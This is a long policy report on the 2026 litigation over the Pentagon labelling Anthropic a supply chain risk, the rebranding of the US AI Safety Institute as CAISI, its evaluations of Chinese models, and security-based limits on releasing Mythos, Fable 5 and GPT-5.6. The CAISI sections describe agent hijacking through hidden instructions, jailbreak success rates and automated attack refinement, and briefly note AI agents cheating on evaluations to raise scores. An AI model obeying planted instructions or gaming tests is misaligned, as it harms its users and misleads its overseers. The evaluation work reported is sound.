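Lin found direct evidence of motive in the officials' own words. Hegseth had attacked Anthropic's "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric" the day after Amodei publicly refused the Pentagon's demand. Michael's memorandum then listed the company's hostility in the press among the reasons its risk level had risen.

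The government answered that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without penalty, and that officials acted only when it refused the contract term. Lin replied that the Pentagon had accepted the company's restrictions for about two years and praised its work. The government's lawyers had also argued in another filing that Anthropic might secretly alter Claude whatever the contract said, so Lin concluded that signing would not have protected the company.

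Katsas agreed that Anthropic's advocacy of AI safety was protected speech, but found that it had not caused the exclusion. In his account, the Pentagon excluded the company because of its "refusal to assent to a contract term that the Department deemed essential", not because of its support for more AI regulation.

That answer does not fully address Lin's finding, which mainly concerned Anthropic's public criticism of the Pentagon during the dispute rather than its long-standing support for regulation. Officials might have tolerated years of essays about AI policy and still have retaliated when the company embarrassed them in the press.

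The two explanations differ on whether the Pentagon would have designated Anthropic a supply chain risk if it had refused quietly. The best evidence for the Pentagon's explanation is Hegseth's ultimatum of 24 February, which came two days before Amodei's statement and did not require Anthropic to stay silent. But the press had already been covering the dispute for weeks, and Lin found no discussion of any supply chain risk in the record from before the dispute became public. The ultimatum shows that refusal was enough to trigger the designation in late February, but not that Hegseth would have chosen so severe a penalty if the refusal had stayed private.

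The contract explanation can account for why the Pentagon stopped buying Claude, and perhaps why it kept Claude out of its contractors' military work, but not why the housing finance agency had to stop using Claude or why a company that sells boots to the Army could not use it for payroll. The last two measures did nothing to get the Pentagon a model without restrictions.

The breadth of the government's actions also affected which legal test applied. Courts allow the government more control over the speech of its employees and contractors than over the public's, because an employer or buyer must be able to run its operations. They weigh the government's practical needs against the speaker's rights, a test called *Pickering* balancing after a 1968 Supreme Court case. Lin held that the test did not apply because a ban across the whole government and a boycott by private companies go far beyond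 managing a contract. She added that Anthropic would have won under it anyway.

The courts differed partly because they reviewed different actions. The D.C. Circuit reviewed only the designation under the 2018 law, while Lin considered the posts and the section 3252 designation together. A judge could consistently find that the posts were retaliation and that a narrower exclusion was not. But the courts also conflict on why Hegseth made the designations, because Lin held that the section 3252 designation was retaliation too. Hegseth made both designations on the same day, and the Pentagon defended both largely with Michael's memorandum.

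If the Ninth Circuit reviews Lin's finding, the government will probably rely on that court's ruling earlier in 2026 in a federal employees' union's case against Trump. The judges found that hostile remarks in talking points issued with an executive order did not prove retaliation, because Trump would have signed the order anyway on legitimate security grounds. Lin considered that case different because the hostile language about Anthropic was in the challenged actions themselves.

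### Notice and the claim of urgency

The Fifth Amendment's due process clause generally requires the government to warn people and hear their objections before it takes away something they have a right to. Lin held that the designation and the posts had deprived Anthropic of a protected interest because they both damaged its reputation and took away its right to compete for federal work. The Supreme Court applied the same principle in 1971 to a law under which officials posted the names of "excessive" drinkers and barred shops from selling them liquor.

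In a real emergency, officials can give notice after they act, for instance if a terrorist group would move its money on hearing of a plan to freeze it. Lin found no such emergency here. The Pentagon decides when to install a new version of Claude, so it had time to send a letter about any danger in a future version. She also thought a warning would have been useful, because Anthropic could have explained at once that it has no access to deployed models.

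The 2018 law also normally requires notice. Hegseth cited urgency to skip it, and Anthropic argued that he had no grounds to do so. According to Bot Mutiny, the majority held that any mistake was harmless. The Pentagon had sent Anthropic its supporting materials on 19 March, the company had replied, and Hegseth had considered and rejected the reply in June. Katsas wrote that Anthropic had "already mounted a failed challenge" and so could not show that an earlier hearing would have helped. On the constitutional claim, he held that the Pentagon could exclude the company before hearing from it because of the need to act quickly.

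Hegseth's refusal in June is only weak evidence that he would have refused in February. By June he had publicly called the decision final, his department had spent three months removing Claude, and its lawyers were defending him in two courts. Officials can change their minds much more easily before an announcement than after one, which is the main reason for requiring notice first.

The D.C. Circuit's earlier decisions make the ruling harder to defend. In 2001 and 2010 the court required advance notice for groups that the State Department meant to designate as foreign terrorist organisations, unless the government could show a specific need for secrecy or speed. On 18 August 2026, five weeks before the Anthropic decision, the court applied the rule to Hesai, a Chinese manufacturer of laser sensors that the Pentagon had listed as a Chinese military company. It said it could not presume that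 an earlier chance to respond would have made no difference. Lin relied on all three cases.

Lin and the majority directly conflict on due process, since both applied the same clause of the Constitution to designations that Hegseth made on the same day. But winning on this point alone might not help Anthropic much. In those three cases, the D.C. Circuit sent the matter back for a fairer procedure and left the designation in place in the meantime.

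### How far judges should defer

Judges usually defer to the executive on national security, because officials have secret information and expertise that courts lack, and because voters can hold a president responsible for a mistake. Neither court rejected this principle, but they differed over how much evidence a defence secretary must produce before judges should defer.

Lin wrote that the section 3252 designation could not be upheld even with "maximum deference", because the government had offered no concrete reason to expect sabotage. She cited the Supreme Court's 2010 statement that security concerns "do not warrant abdication of the judicial role". She also relied on the Court's 2019 census decision, which rejected a contrived explanation for adding a citizenship question.

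She also concluded that the Pentagon's explanation was contrived, partly because its account of the danger had changed, Michael had continued contract talks, and the government had later worked with Anthropic on its Mythos model. The speed of the process was another reason. Michael wrote his risk assessment one business day after Hegseth's post, whereas officials in an immigration case that the government cited as a precedent had spent six weeks reconsidering a policy before reaching the conclusion they were known to prefer.

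The law also required Hegseth to tell Congress which less intrusive measures he had considered and why they would not work. He sent six identical letters to congressional committees that discussed no such measures. Lin treated this as a serious breach because Congress had included the requirement in place of the usual protections for contractors. The majority, by contrast, accepted a "clean break".

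Katsas found that the Pentagon had "ample support" for its conclusion. He reasoned that Anthropic's inability to switch Claude off remotely did not matter, because the Pentagon cannot rely on AI systems "trapped in amber" and Anthropic decides how to train the new versions. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, he considered weighing the risks of a new technology part of the secretary's job.

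Both courts accepted that nobody can fully inspect a large AI model, but they drew different conclusions from that fact. At the July hearing, government lawyers had called the models "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon had to be able to trust the supplier, an argument similar to Rao's remark about a black box. Lin answered that every developer's model is opaque, so opacity could not explain why the Pentagon had singled out Anthropic.

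Each argument is sound for a different purpose. The quoted definition from the 2018 law doesn't require comparing a product's safety with that of its competitors, so the Pentagon could exclude one risky product without excluding every risky product. But the comparison is essential to deciding whether an exclusion was retaliation. If several suppliers pose the same technical risk and officials exclude only the one that criticised them, a judge should want a better explanation than the shared risk.

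Thayer, who supported the Pentagon in court, conceded Lin's point that the phrase "national security" cannot end judicial review, but complained that she gave too little weight to operational uncertainty. That uncertainty is a real problem, but Lin left the Pentagon free to avoid it by using its normal procedures to stop buying Claude. She required more evidence only for the further step of labeling the company a security risk.

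The courts had slightly different records, which may partly explain why they disagreed. Lin had mainly the file from the first days of March, while the D.C. Circuit was also reviewing Hegseth's June decision, which he made after reading Anthropic's reply. But the two opinions are hard to reconcile on how closely a judge should examine a secretary's stated reasons.

### What remains in force

| Government action | Position after the rulings |
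|---|---|
| Trump's order that all agencies stop using Claude | Unlawful; agencies may not carry it out |
| Hegseth's ban on contractors doing any business with Anthropic | Unlawful |
| Designation under section 3252 | Set aside |
| Designation under section 4713 | In force |

Civilian agencies may therefore buy Claude again, although Lin did not order them to. A defence contractor may use it for commercial work but not on Pentagon contracts. The Pentagon has kept most of what it needs to remove Claude from its own supply chain, but Anthropic has regained access to the rest of its market. Lin also refused the government's request to delay her permanent injunction by a week, noting that officials had obeyed the temporary one for five months without identifying any harm from it.

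On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear its case, either before the same three judges or before the full court, which lawyers call rehearing en banc. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) describes four arguments in the petition:

- The majority's reading of the 2018 law gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, with no need for evidence of hostility or bad motive.
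- Hegseth avoided the law's notice requirement with a single sentence about urgency, and the majority was wrong to call this harmless.
- An American company has received "less procedural protection than purported foreign terrorist organizations".
- The majority found no retaliation despite Hegseth's own words, whereas Lin found direct evidence of it.

The complaint about notice looks like the strongest ground for rehearing, because full courts rehear cases partly to keep their own decisions consistent, and *Hesai* was only weeks old. The argument about unchecked power matters more for other companies, and winning it would help Anthropic more, since a narrower definition could end the designation instead of sending it back for a better procedure.

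The full court had not ruled on the petition by 20 November, when Morse predicted it would probably take the case. He based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit reversed rulings that had favoured the executive. Three cases are a small sample, and courts grant few such petitions. Even if the judges agree to a rehearing, the designation will stay in force unless they suspend it or rule for Anthropic. The losing side could then ask the Supreme Court to hear the case.

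## How federal safety testing became security testing

The judges in both Anthropic cases accepted that nobody can fully inspect a large AI model, so a government that wants to know how a model will behave has to test it. The main federal testing group is at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. The group began as the US AI Safety Institute, became CAISI in June 2025, and had a third name by late October 2026. Its staff kept doing much of the same technical work, so comparing the old and new mandates helps show what officials objected to in "safety".

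### The AI Safety Institute before 2025

The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, at a summit on AI safety in Britain. Elizabeth Kelly became its first director the following February, and its initial budget was $10 million, according to EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*, a wiki article. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that leading developers voluntarily agreed to share details of their models with the institute. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Apple and Meta signed up to help with its guidelines and standards, but Elon Musk's xAI and Tesla did not, Fortune (2025) reported.

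The institute drafted guidance to help developers evaluate and reduce the risks of their models. It also worked with a consortium of more than 280 organisations, which had a group on chemical and biological security. In January 2025 its staff published experiments on agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or document and an AI agent obeys them instead of its user.

A month later the institute's future was in doubt because its supporters expected the new administration to cut NIST's staff. Alexandra Reeve Givens, who runs the Center for Democracy and Technology, told Fortune that eliminating the institute "would do nothing to make U.S. AI companies more competitive".

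### New instructions and a new name

In March 2025, before it renamed the institute, NIST sent the institute's research partners a new agreement, according to *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove ‘Ideological Bias’*, a WIRED report reposted by EMEA Tribune. NIST removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of partners, treating safety and fairness as parts of one programme. It asked partners to prioritise "reducing ideological bias" instead. It also dropped work on authenticating content, tracking its origin and labelling synthetic content.

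Lutnick announced the new name on 3 June. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he said that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". He promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators, then promised in the next sentence that CAISI would keep commercial AI "secure to our national security standards". Paulo Carvao (2025), writing for Harvard's Kennedy School the next day, called this language "somewhat contradictory".

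Lutnick had some grounds for his complaint, since Biden had used the Defense Production Act, a security law, to make developers report on their models. But the institute's arrangements with developers were voluntary, and Lutnick kept that system. He also kept national security as the reason for testing, so he was objecting to what the previous administration had counted as national security.

| Subject | What happened to it in 2025 |
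|---|---|
| Cyber, biological and chemical risks | Kept, as examples of the "demonstrable risks" that CAISI should focus on |
| Voluntary agreements with developers | Kept |
| Guidelines for developers | Kept, but now about security |
| Fairness | Dropped; partners were to reduce "ideological bias" instead |
| Misinformation and synthetic content | Dropped, except for foreign influence through foreign models |
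| Foreign AI systems | Added: their capabilities, adoption, vulnerabilities and possible backdoors |
| Foreign regulation | Added: CAISI should guard against "burdensome and unnecessary" rules on American technology |
| International standards | Added: CAISI should help to ensure American dominance |

Some of the work that CAISI dropped continued elsewhere in NIST. Slides that NIST (2026) presented to its advisory committee in March include a project on detecting deepfakes for use in court. When NIST relaunched the consortium that spring, it removed "safety" from the name, according to FedScoop. But one of the six new groups studies "Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations" (ANSI (2026)). NIST also said it was restarting the group on chemical and biological security, which had evidently lapsed even though the administration said it wanted to keep that subject.

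The mandate does not mention loss of control. The phrase "such as" leaves room for it, but "demonstrable" could be an obstacle, because testers may have to look for a new danger before anyone can demonstrate it. CAISI has still done some work in this area. It published research on how AI agents cheat on evaluations to get higher scores. Engineers who want trustworthy test results have to study this cheating whether or not the mandate mentions alignment. NIST has since issued practices for handling incidents during training and testing.

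### What CAISI measures in Chinese models

CAISI's first large report under the new mandate, published on 30 September 2025, compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* gives the main results:

- **Hijacking.** Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as agents built on American frontier models to follow an attacker's instructions. In a simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole passwords.
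- **Jailbreaking.** With a common technique for getting round a model's refusals, the same DeepSeek model answered 94% of openly malicious requests. The American models answered 8%.
- **Chinese Communist Party narratives.** DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading ones.
- **Cost.** One American model did similar work for 35% less on average. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identified it as GPT-5 mini.

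Lutnick used the report to declare that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was dangerous.

Some of CAISI's later findings were inconvenient for the secretary. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, published in May 2026, found that the Chinese model cost less than the most comparable American one on five of seven benchmarks. CAISI had also committed to a set of benchmarks in advance so that it could not choose them based on the results.

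CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) describes its methods in the most detail. Z.ai, a Beijing company, released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026 as an open-weight model, and CAISI judged that it was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. The testers downloaded the model and ran it on their own servers.

They first measured what GLM-5.2 could do. In ExploitBench, a model gets a version of Chrome's JavaScript engine with a known flaw, along with the patch that fixes it, and has to build the most powerful attack it can. The test covers 41 flaws, and a model earns points for each of 16 steps, from triggering a crash to running its own code. GLM-5.2 earned 21.4% of the points, compared with 40.7% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 57.2% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. In PortBench, an ordinary programming test in which a model rewrites a tool in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7%,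 compared with 78.0% for GPT-5.5 and 80.1% for Mythos Preview.

To test hijacking, CAISI gave the model a simulated office with invented emails, calendar entries and documents, and hid attacks among them. It tried 31 publicly known attacks on a development set, chose the best one for each situation, and then measured how often that attack worked in new scenarios. None succeeded against GLM-5.2. CAISI then used an automated system that keeps modifying an attack until it works. GLM-5.2 resisted these attacks for longer than the other open-weight models, but not for as long as the closed American ones.

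The last tests measured refusals. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, and public jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. But when CAISI asked it to build working exploits in ten ExploitBench tasks, without stating a malicious purpose, it never refused. It also answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than the American models, though less often than other Chinese models.

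| Test | Kind of harm | Earlier label |
|---|---|---|
| Building exploits | Misuse | Safety test of a dangerous capability |
| Hijacking | Misuse by an outsider, through a failure to follow the user | Safety or security test |
| Refusing hacking and biology requests, with and without jailbreaks | Misuse | Safety test |
| Repeating party narratives (DeepSeek report) | Misinformation | Test for bias or misinformation |
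| Rewriting software, mathematics, science | None directly | Capability test |

CAISI calls the refusal tests "safeguards" tests, but a safety team at a frontier developer would recognise all of them. The institute had published hijacking experiments while it still had "safety" in its name. CAISI qualifies its comparison of refusals by noting that it tested the American models with their developers' extra filters switched on and GLM-5.2 with none, because that is how people normally get each product. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can also remove its refusals altogether, so good behaviour in these tests offers only limited protection.

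CAISI also converts scores into an estimate of China's lag, using a method that psychologists developed for exams. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and the model solves the task with probability

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)).

CAISI estimates the models' abilities and the tasks' difficulties by finding the values that best fit all the results. On its published scale, 400 extra points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. On a task that DeepSeek would solve half the time, GPT-5.5 would therefore succeed about 93% of the time. DeepSeek's score was close to that of GPT-5, which was about eight months older.

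GLM-5.2 matched a six-month-old American model in general ability and a four-month-old one in hacking. This lag is the official measure most relevant to the argument that safety delays could make the United States lose its lead, and the smaller lag should interest people who make that argument. But two models from different companies are too few to show a trend, and CAISI's charts do not include unreleased models.

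### Agreements, money and staff

CAISI's memoranda with frontier developers give it access to their models before and after release, and let it share results confidentially with the developers so they can improve their safeguards. According to NIST's March slides, developers also waive their terms of service so that testers can try to jailbreak the models. So safety-minded developers will set aside usage restrictions for a government customer in at least one case, when the purpose is to find flaws.

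Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed new agreements in 2026, and CAISI renegotiated the earlier ones to fit Lutnick's directives (CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026)). ExecutiveGov's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* linked the new agreements to national-security testing. CAISI also chairs a task force on such testing, with members from the Pentagon, the National Security Agency, the National Institutes of Health and the departments of energy and homeland security. Trump's June 2026 order on voluntary pre-release testing made expertise in this area more important to the government.

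Congress gave CAISI up to $10 million for fiscal 2026, the same sum the institute started with. On 25 June the House science committee voted unanimously for a bill that would write the centre into law, fund it at $20 million a year and rename it again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. Representative Jay Obernolte, the bill's sponsor, called that sum "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, but withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew the right figure (Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026)). He also withdrew a proposal to remove a cap on how many technical experts the centre could hire.

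CAISI has also lacked stable leadership. The Commerce Department hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc 2026, *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*). The head of NIST has since also served as acting director, and other staff have left.

### Protection or narrowing

Writing for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, Chris MacKenzie welcomed the renaming in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* as a continuation of the institute's "core mission under a new name". On this reading, calling the institute's technical work "security" protected it from an administration that was hostile to "safety" and might otherwise have ended it. A project with the company Scale AI is good evidence of continuity. It began in February 2025 under the Safety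 Institute and produced its first benchmark in October 2026, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). The benchmark has 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Scale's finding that models usually answered even the questions they had recognised as potentially dangerous is as much about safety as anything the old institute studied.

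xAI's agreement also fits this reading, since Musk's companies had stayed out of the earlier effort. But the name may not deserve the credit. Officials wanted tests for cyberattacks and chemical weapons anyway, and might have kept the testers under any title.

Carvao argued in July 2025 that the change went beyond wording and shifted the focus from long-term risk and public accountability to speed and global competition. NIST's March slides support this. Of CAISI's five focus areas, two are about spreading American AI, one is about tracking competition with China, and two are about security.

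Federal testing has narrowed most clearly in its treatment of misinformation. CAISI still tests whether models repeat a government's misleading claims, but now the claims are the Chinese government's. In NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, for instance, the Chinese model agreed with about 26% of Chinese Communist Party talking points when questioned in Chinese and 7% in English. This is sensible for a security agency to measure, but it doesn't help an American hospital find out whether a model gives worse advice to some patients than to others.

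The new name probably protected, or at least did not harm, the study of weapons and hacking, but the new mandate no longer covers harms that do not involve an enemy. A narrower name does not have to mean a weaker testing agency. Britain also renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, in February 2025, and it spends about eight times as much on it as the United States spends on CAISI.

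The third name changed even less. In autumn 2026, Trump ordered agencies to call AI "super intelligence" (Dinner (2026), in *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'*). Terrill (2026), in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*, reports that some experts consider the term more of an aspiration than a description. CAISI became CAISSI. The mandate in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* repeats the 2025 mandate almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI".

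Two other changes in 2026 may matter more than the names. By August, members of Congress were asking why the centre had stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed. It still issues guidance, including a draft on measuring how much AI helps a user do something harmful. Two former officials also told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. Some people think this could bring the centre more influence and money. Critics fear that officials could soften or suppress findings to please the industry, and that outsiders would have trouble noticing because the centre shares its results on American models with their developers in confidence.

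## How the government came to restrict model releases on security grounds

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced a model that it would not sell to the public, because the model was too good at breaking into computers. The US administration had promised not to hold AI back, but less than three months after the announcement it had set up a review of new models, made Anthropic withdraw two products and persuaded OpenAI to limit a launch.

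### Mythos and the agencies that wanted it

The model, Claude Mythos Preview, was unusually good at finding zero-days, software flaws that the maker does not know about. Anthropic's previous public model had found about 500 of them in open-source software. Logan Graham, who runs the Anthropic team that tests its models for dangers, said that Mythos could find "tens of thousands of vulnerabilities", according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). Some of the bugs it found were apparently decades old and had survived repeated testing by people. In a technical post, Anthropic said that Mythos could find and exploit zero-days in every major operating system and web browser, and that more than 99% of the flaws it had found were still unpatched.

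After finding a flaw, an attacker has to turn it into an "exploit primitive", a small but dependable ability such as reading off-limits memory, and then combine several primitives into a complete break-in. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that Mythos could do both, and that this worried Anthropic more than anything else in its internal tests.

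The company therefore gave Mythos only to selected companies and organisations, in a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their software before attackers had similar tools. In later tests, CAISI also found Mythos Preview well ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at building exploits, so the company's claim was not just marketing, even though developers have a commercial interest in describing their models as frighteningly capable.

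Federal agencies also wanted the model, although the Pentagon still designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reported that by mid-April the White House was discussing its use across the government, and that even officials who disliked Anthropic conceded that its tools mattered for national security. Three days later, Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Pentagon, was already using it. At the time, the Pentagon was arguing in court that Anthropic's products endangered the country.

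Those two positions conflict less than they appear to. An engineer can check whether a bug that Mythos reports is real, so the NSA could use the model to find bugs without trusting Anthropic very much. A commander who relies on a model during an operation has to trust it more. Still, an agency that seriously expected sabotage would probably not start with a tool for breaking into computers.

The White House reportedly also opposed giving Mythos to more outside organisations. According to Claw Times, which relays a Wall Street Journal report at third hand, officials cited the risk of hacking and worried that extra demand would interfere with the government's own use. If so, they had begun to support limits on a release, partly to protect that use.

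### The executive order of 2 June

Trump had planned to sign a broader order on 21 May but postponed it, saying he disliked "certain aspects". He reportedly did so after calls from Sacks, by then his former AI czar, and other technology leaders (Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026) attributes the delay to his fear that the order would weaken America's lead in technology.

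He signed the narrower version, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June. In the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), he again refused to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation", but added that advanced AI brought new national-security considerations. Most of the order is about hacking. Trump told agencies to strengthen their networks, to set up a clearinghouse where government and industry could coordinate the repair of software flaws, and to prosecute people who use AI to break into computers. The part on new models works as follows:

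1. Officials develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities, and the director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
2. A developer can ask whether a model it is building will count.
3. The developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can protect critical infrastructure.

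Under the order, the 30 days come before a model's release to trusted partners, though news reports, including PBS's, usually describe them as coming before public release. Trump set no limit on how long the partners may have the model to themselves, so the public could wait much longer than 30 days even if everyone follows the order.

Taking part is voluntary. Trump wrote that nothing in that section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". According to the law firm King & Spalding, the White House denied in a social media post that it was overseeing models, saying such overreach would have "chilling effects on free speech and innovation". One contributor to the Atlantic Council collection *Reading between the lines of Trump’s new executive order on AI* (Brackett, LaRivee and colleagues) welcomed the order because developers would know what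 to expect without being regulated. The Congressional Research Service noted that a voluntary review could leave gaps, for example if a major developer declined to join or 30 days was too short to find a problem.

Three days after the order, Trump signed a memorandum telling national-security agencies to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff. He also wanted those systems to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", which is close to what developers mean by alignment.

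### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In the second week of June, Anthropic publicly released Fable 5, a limited version of a more powerful model, Mythos 5, which it still restricted to a small group (Associated Press (2026)). On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Lutnick, the commerce secretary, requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model.

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department privately tells a company that it needs a licence for certain exports. The department had often sent such letters to companies selling chip-making equipment to China. Export rules can also apply inside the United States, because sharing controlled technology with a foreigner there legally counts as an export. Lutnick's letter extended those rules by treating the model itself as controlled technology and its use over the internet as a transfer.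 Anthropic would have needed a licence to give access to a customer in Toronto or a foreign engineer in its own offices. It could not separate its users by nationality at short notice, so it turned both models off for everyone.

The letter gave two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis:

- **Emerging technology.** A 2018 law, the Export Control Reform Act, lets the department put interim controls on new technologies that are essential to national security.
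- **Foreign military intelligence.** Export regulations let it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

Mayer Brown found both grounds novel as Lutnick applied them. The department had never treated an AI model, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, it had said that using software remotely was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that legislators thought it had none. The rule on military intelligence applies to particular countries, but the letter covered foreigners from every country. Mayer Brown nevertheless thought the underlying fear, that foreign intelligence services would want these models, had a factual basis. An Anthropic customer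 with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive.

The government did not publish its reasons. According to press reports cited by Mayer Brown, an American company had warned senior officials about a jailbreak that gave access to unrestricted hacking abilities. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic replied that officials had given it only verbal evidence, and that the jailbreak essentially consisted of asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. It said the demonstration had found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models, including GPT-5.5, could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic, the American and British governments and outside companies had tested Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours without finding a universal jailbreak.

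Anthropic's comparison with GPT-5.5 is persuasive if the demonstration showed everything the method could do, but officials had reason to worry that it did not. Fable was a restricted relative of a model that Anthropic itself considered too dangerous for general release, so a gap in its safeguards could matter more than the same gap in a weaker model. Anthropic argued, however, that no developer can currently prevent every jailbreak, and that holding everyone to that standard would "essentially halt all new model deployments". The government has not publicly explained why it applied the standard only to Anthropic. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* noted speculation that the reason was the company's dispute with the Pentagon.

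Anthropic said that government officials should be able to block unsafe releases, but under a law with a transparent and fair process "grounded in technical facts".

On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic's own foreign employees and certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5, the more powerful of the two models, but he kept the controls on Fable. The partners were organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. The department then lifted the remaining controls, and both models returned on 1 July. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported that it was unclear what had changed officials' minds.

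### The limited release of GPT-5.6

In the same weeks, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the White House science office asked OpenAI to release its next model, GPT-5.6, only to partners the government had approved. They cited security concerns. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called it the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch.

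OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it gave GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies (Axios, *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions*, 2026). Altman had planned an open launch and called the change "bad news" when he announced it (Center for American Progress, a think tank, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*). He told staff the limited release was the best way to get the model to everyone quickly, according to The Information.

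Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI called its limits voluntary, unlike Anthropic's. OpenAI also said such a process should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from users who needed them, including people defending computer networks (*OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*). On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

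| Action | Stated reason | Legal basis | Effect on the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | New hacking abilities | The president's general authority; participation is voluntary | Up to 30 days' government access, then a partner stage of any length |
| Controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | National security; reportedly a jailbreak | Export Control Reform Act and export regulations | Fable unavailable for 19 days |
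| Limits on GPT-5.6 | Security concerns | A request, with no published legal basis | Delay of at least 12 days |

These delays lasted two or three weeks, about as long as the one OpenAI later imposed on itself over GPT-6.1 Astra. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that the restrictions could slow American innovation and help Chinese competitors. Officials had long made the same argument against safety rules, but they evidently thought the delays worthwhile when they believed in the danger.

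### Whether the system amounts to licensing

In the Lawfare article *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) called the arrangement a de facto licensing system. Conner, who also wrote the Center for American Progress piece, argues that no single step created a licence but that together the steps have the same effect. Officials decide what standard a model must meet, who gets it early and when everyone else may have it, and developers considering refusal have already seen what happened to Fable.

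Some of the administration's usual allies agree. *What Should Be Done* (2026), a post by the Foundation for American Innovation, called the June order a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, the think tank that had welcomed Vance's Paris speech, expected the result to be "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than Biden's policy (Semafor).

The administration has a fair defence. Trump explicitly ruled out using the review to create a licence, OpenAI agreed to its limits, and the government lifted both restrictions within weeks. The action against Anthropic did not breach the order's terms, though the Center for American Progress calls it a "stark contradiction" of the order. Trump's promise covered only the section on model reviews, and elsewhere the order preserved agencies' existing legal powers. Lutnick was using, or at least claimed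 to be using, one of those powers.

Nobody knows what would happen if a developer declined a request, because no developer has publicly done so. OpenAI had good reason not to decline, because its main competitor's best models had been offline for about two weeks when the request became public. A request in those circumstances carries an implied threat, even if the officials making it do not intend one. It is therefore reasonable to call the system de facto licensing for the few companies at the frontier, but not for the rest of the industry, which can release models as before.

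A formal licensing law would probably cover more companies, but it could also give each of them published criteria, a written decision and a right of appeal. Developers are guaranteed none of these now. The Center for American Progress imagines officials giving the Republican National Committee early access to a model before an election and refusing it to the Democrats. There is no evidence that anything like this has happened, but outsiders would struggle to find out if it did.

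### The unpublished framework

Officials finished the details of the review by their 1 August deadline but declined to publish them. An official quoted in Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) said that the details being unclassified did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft.

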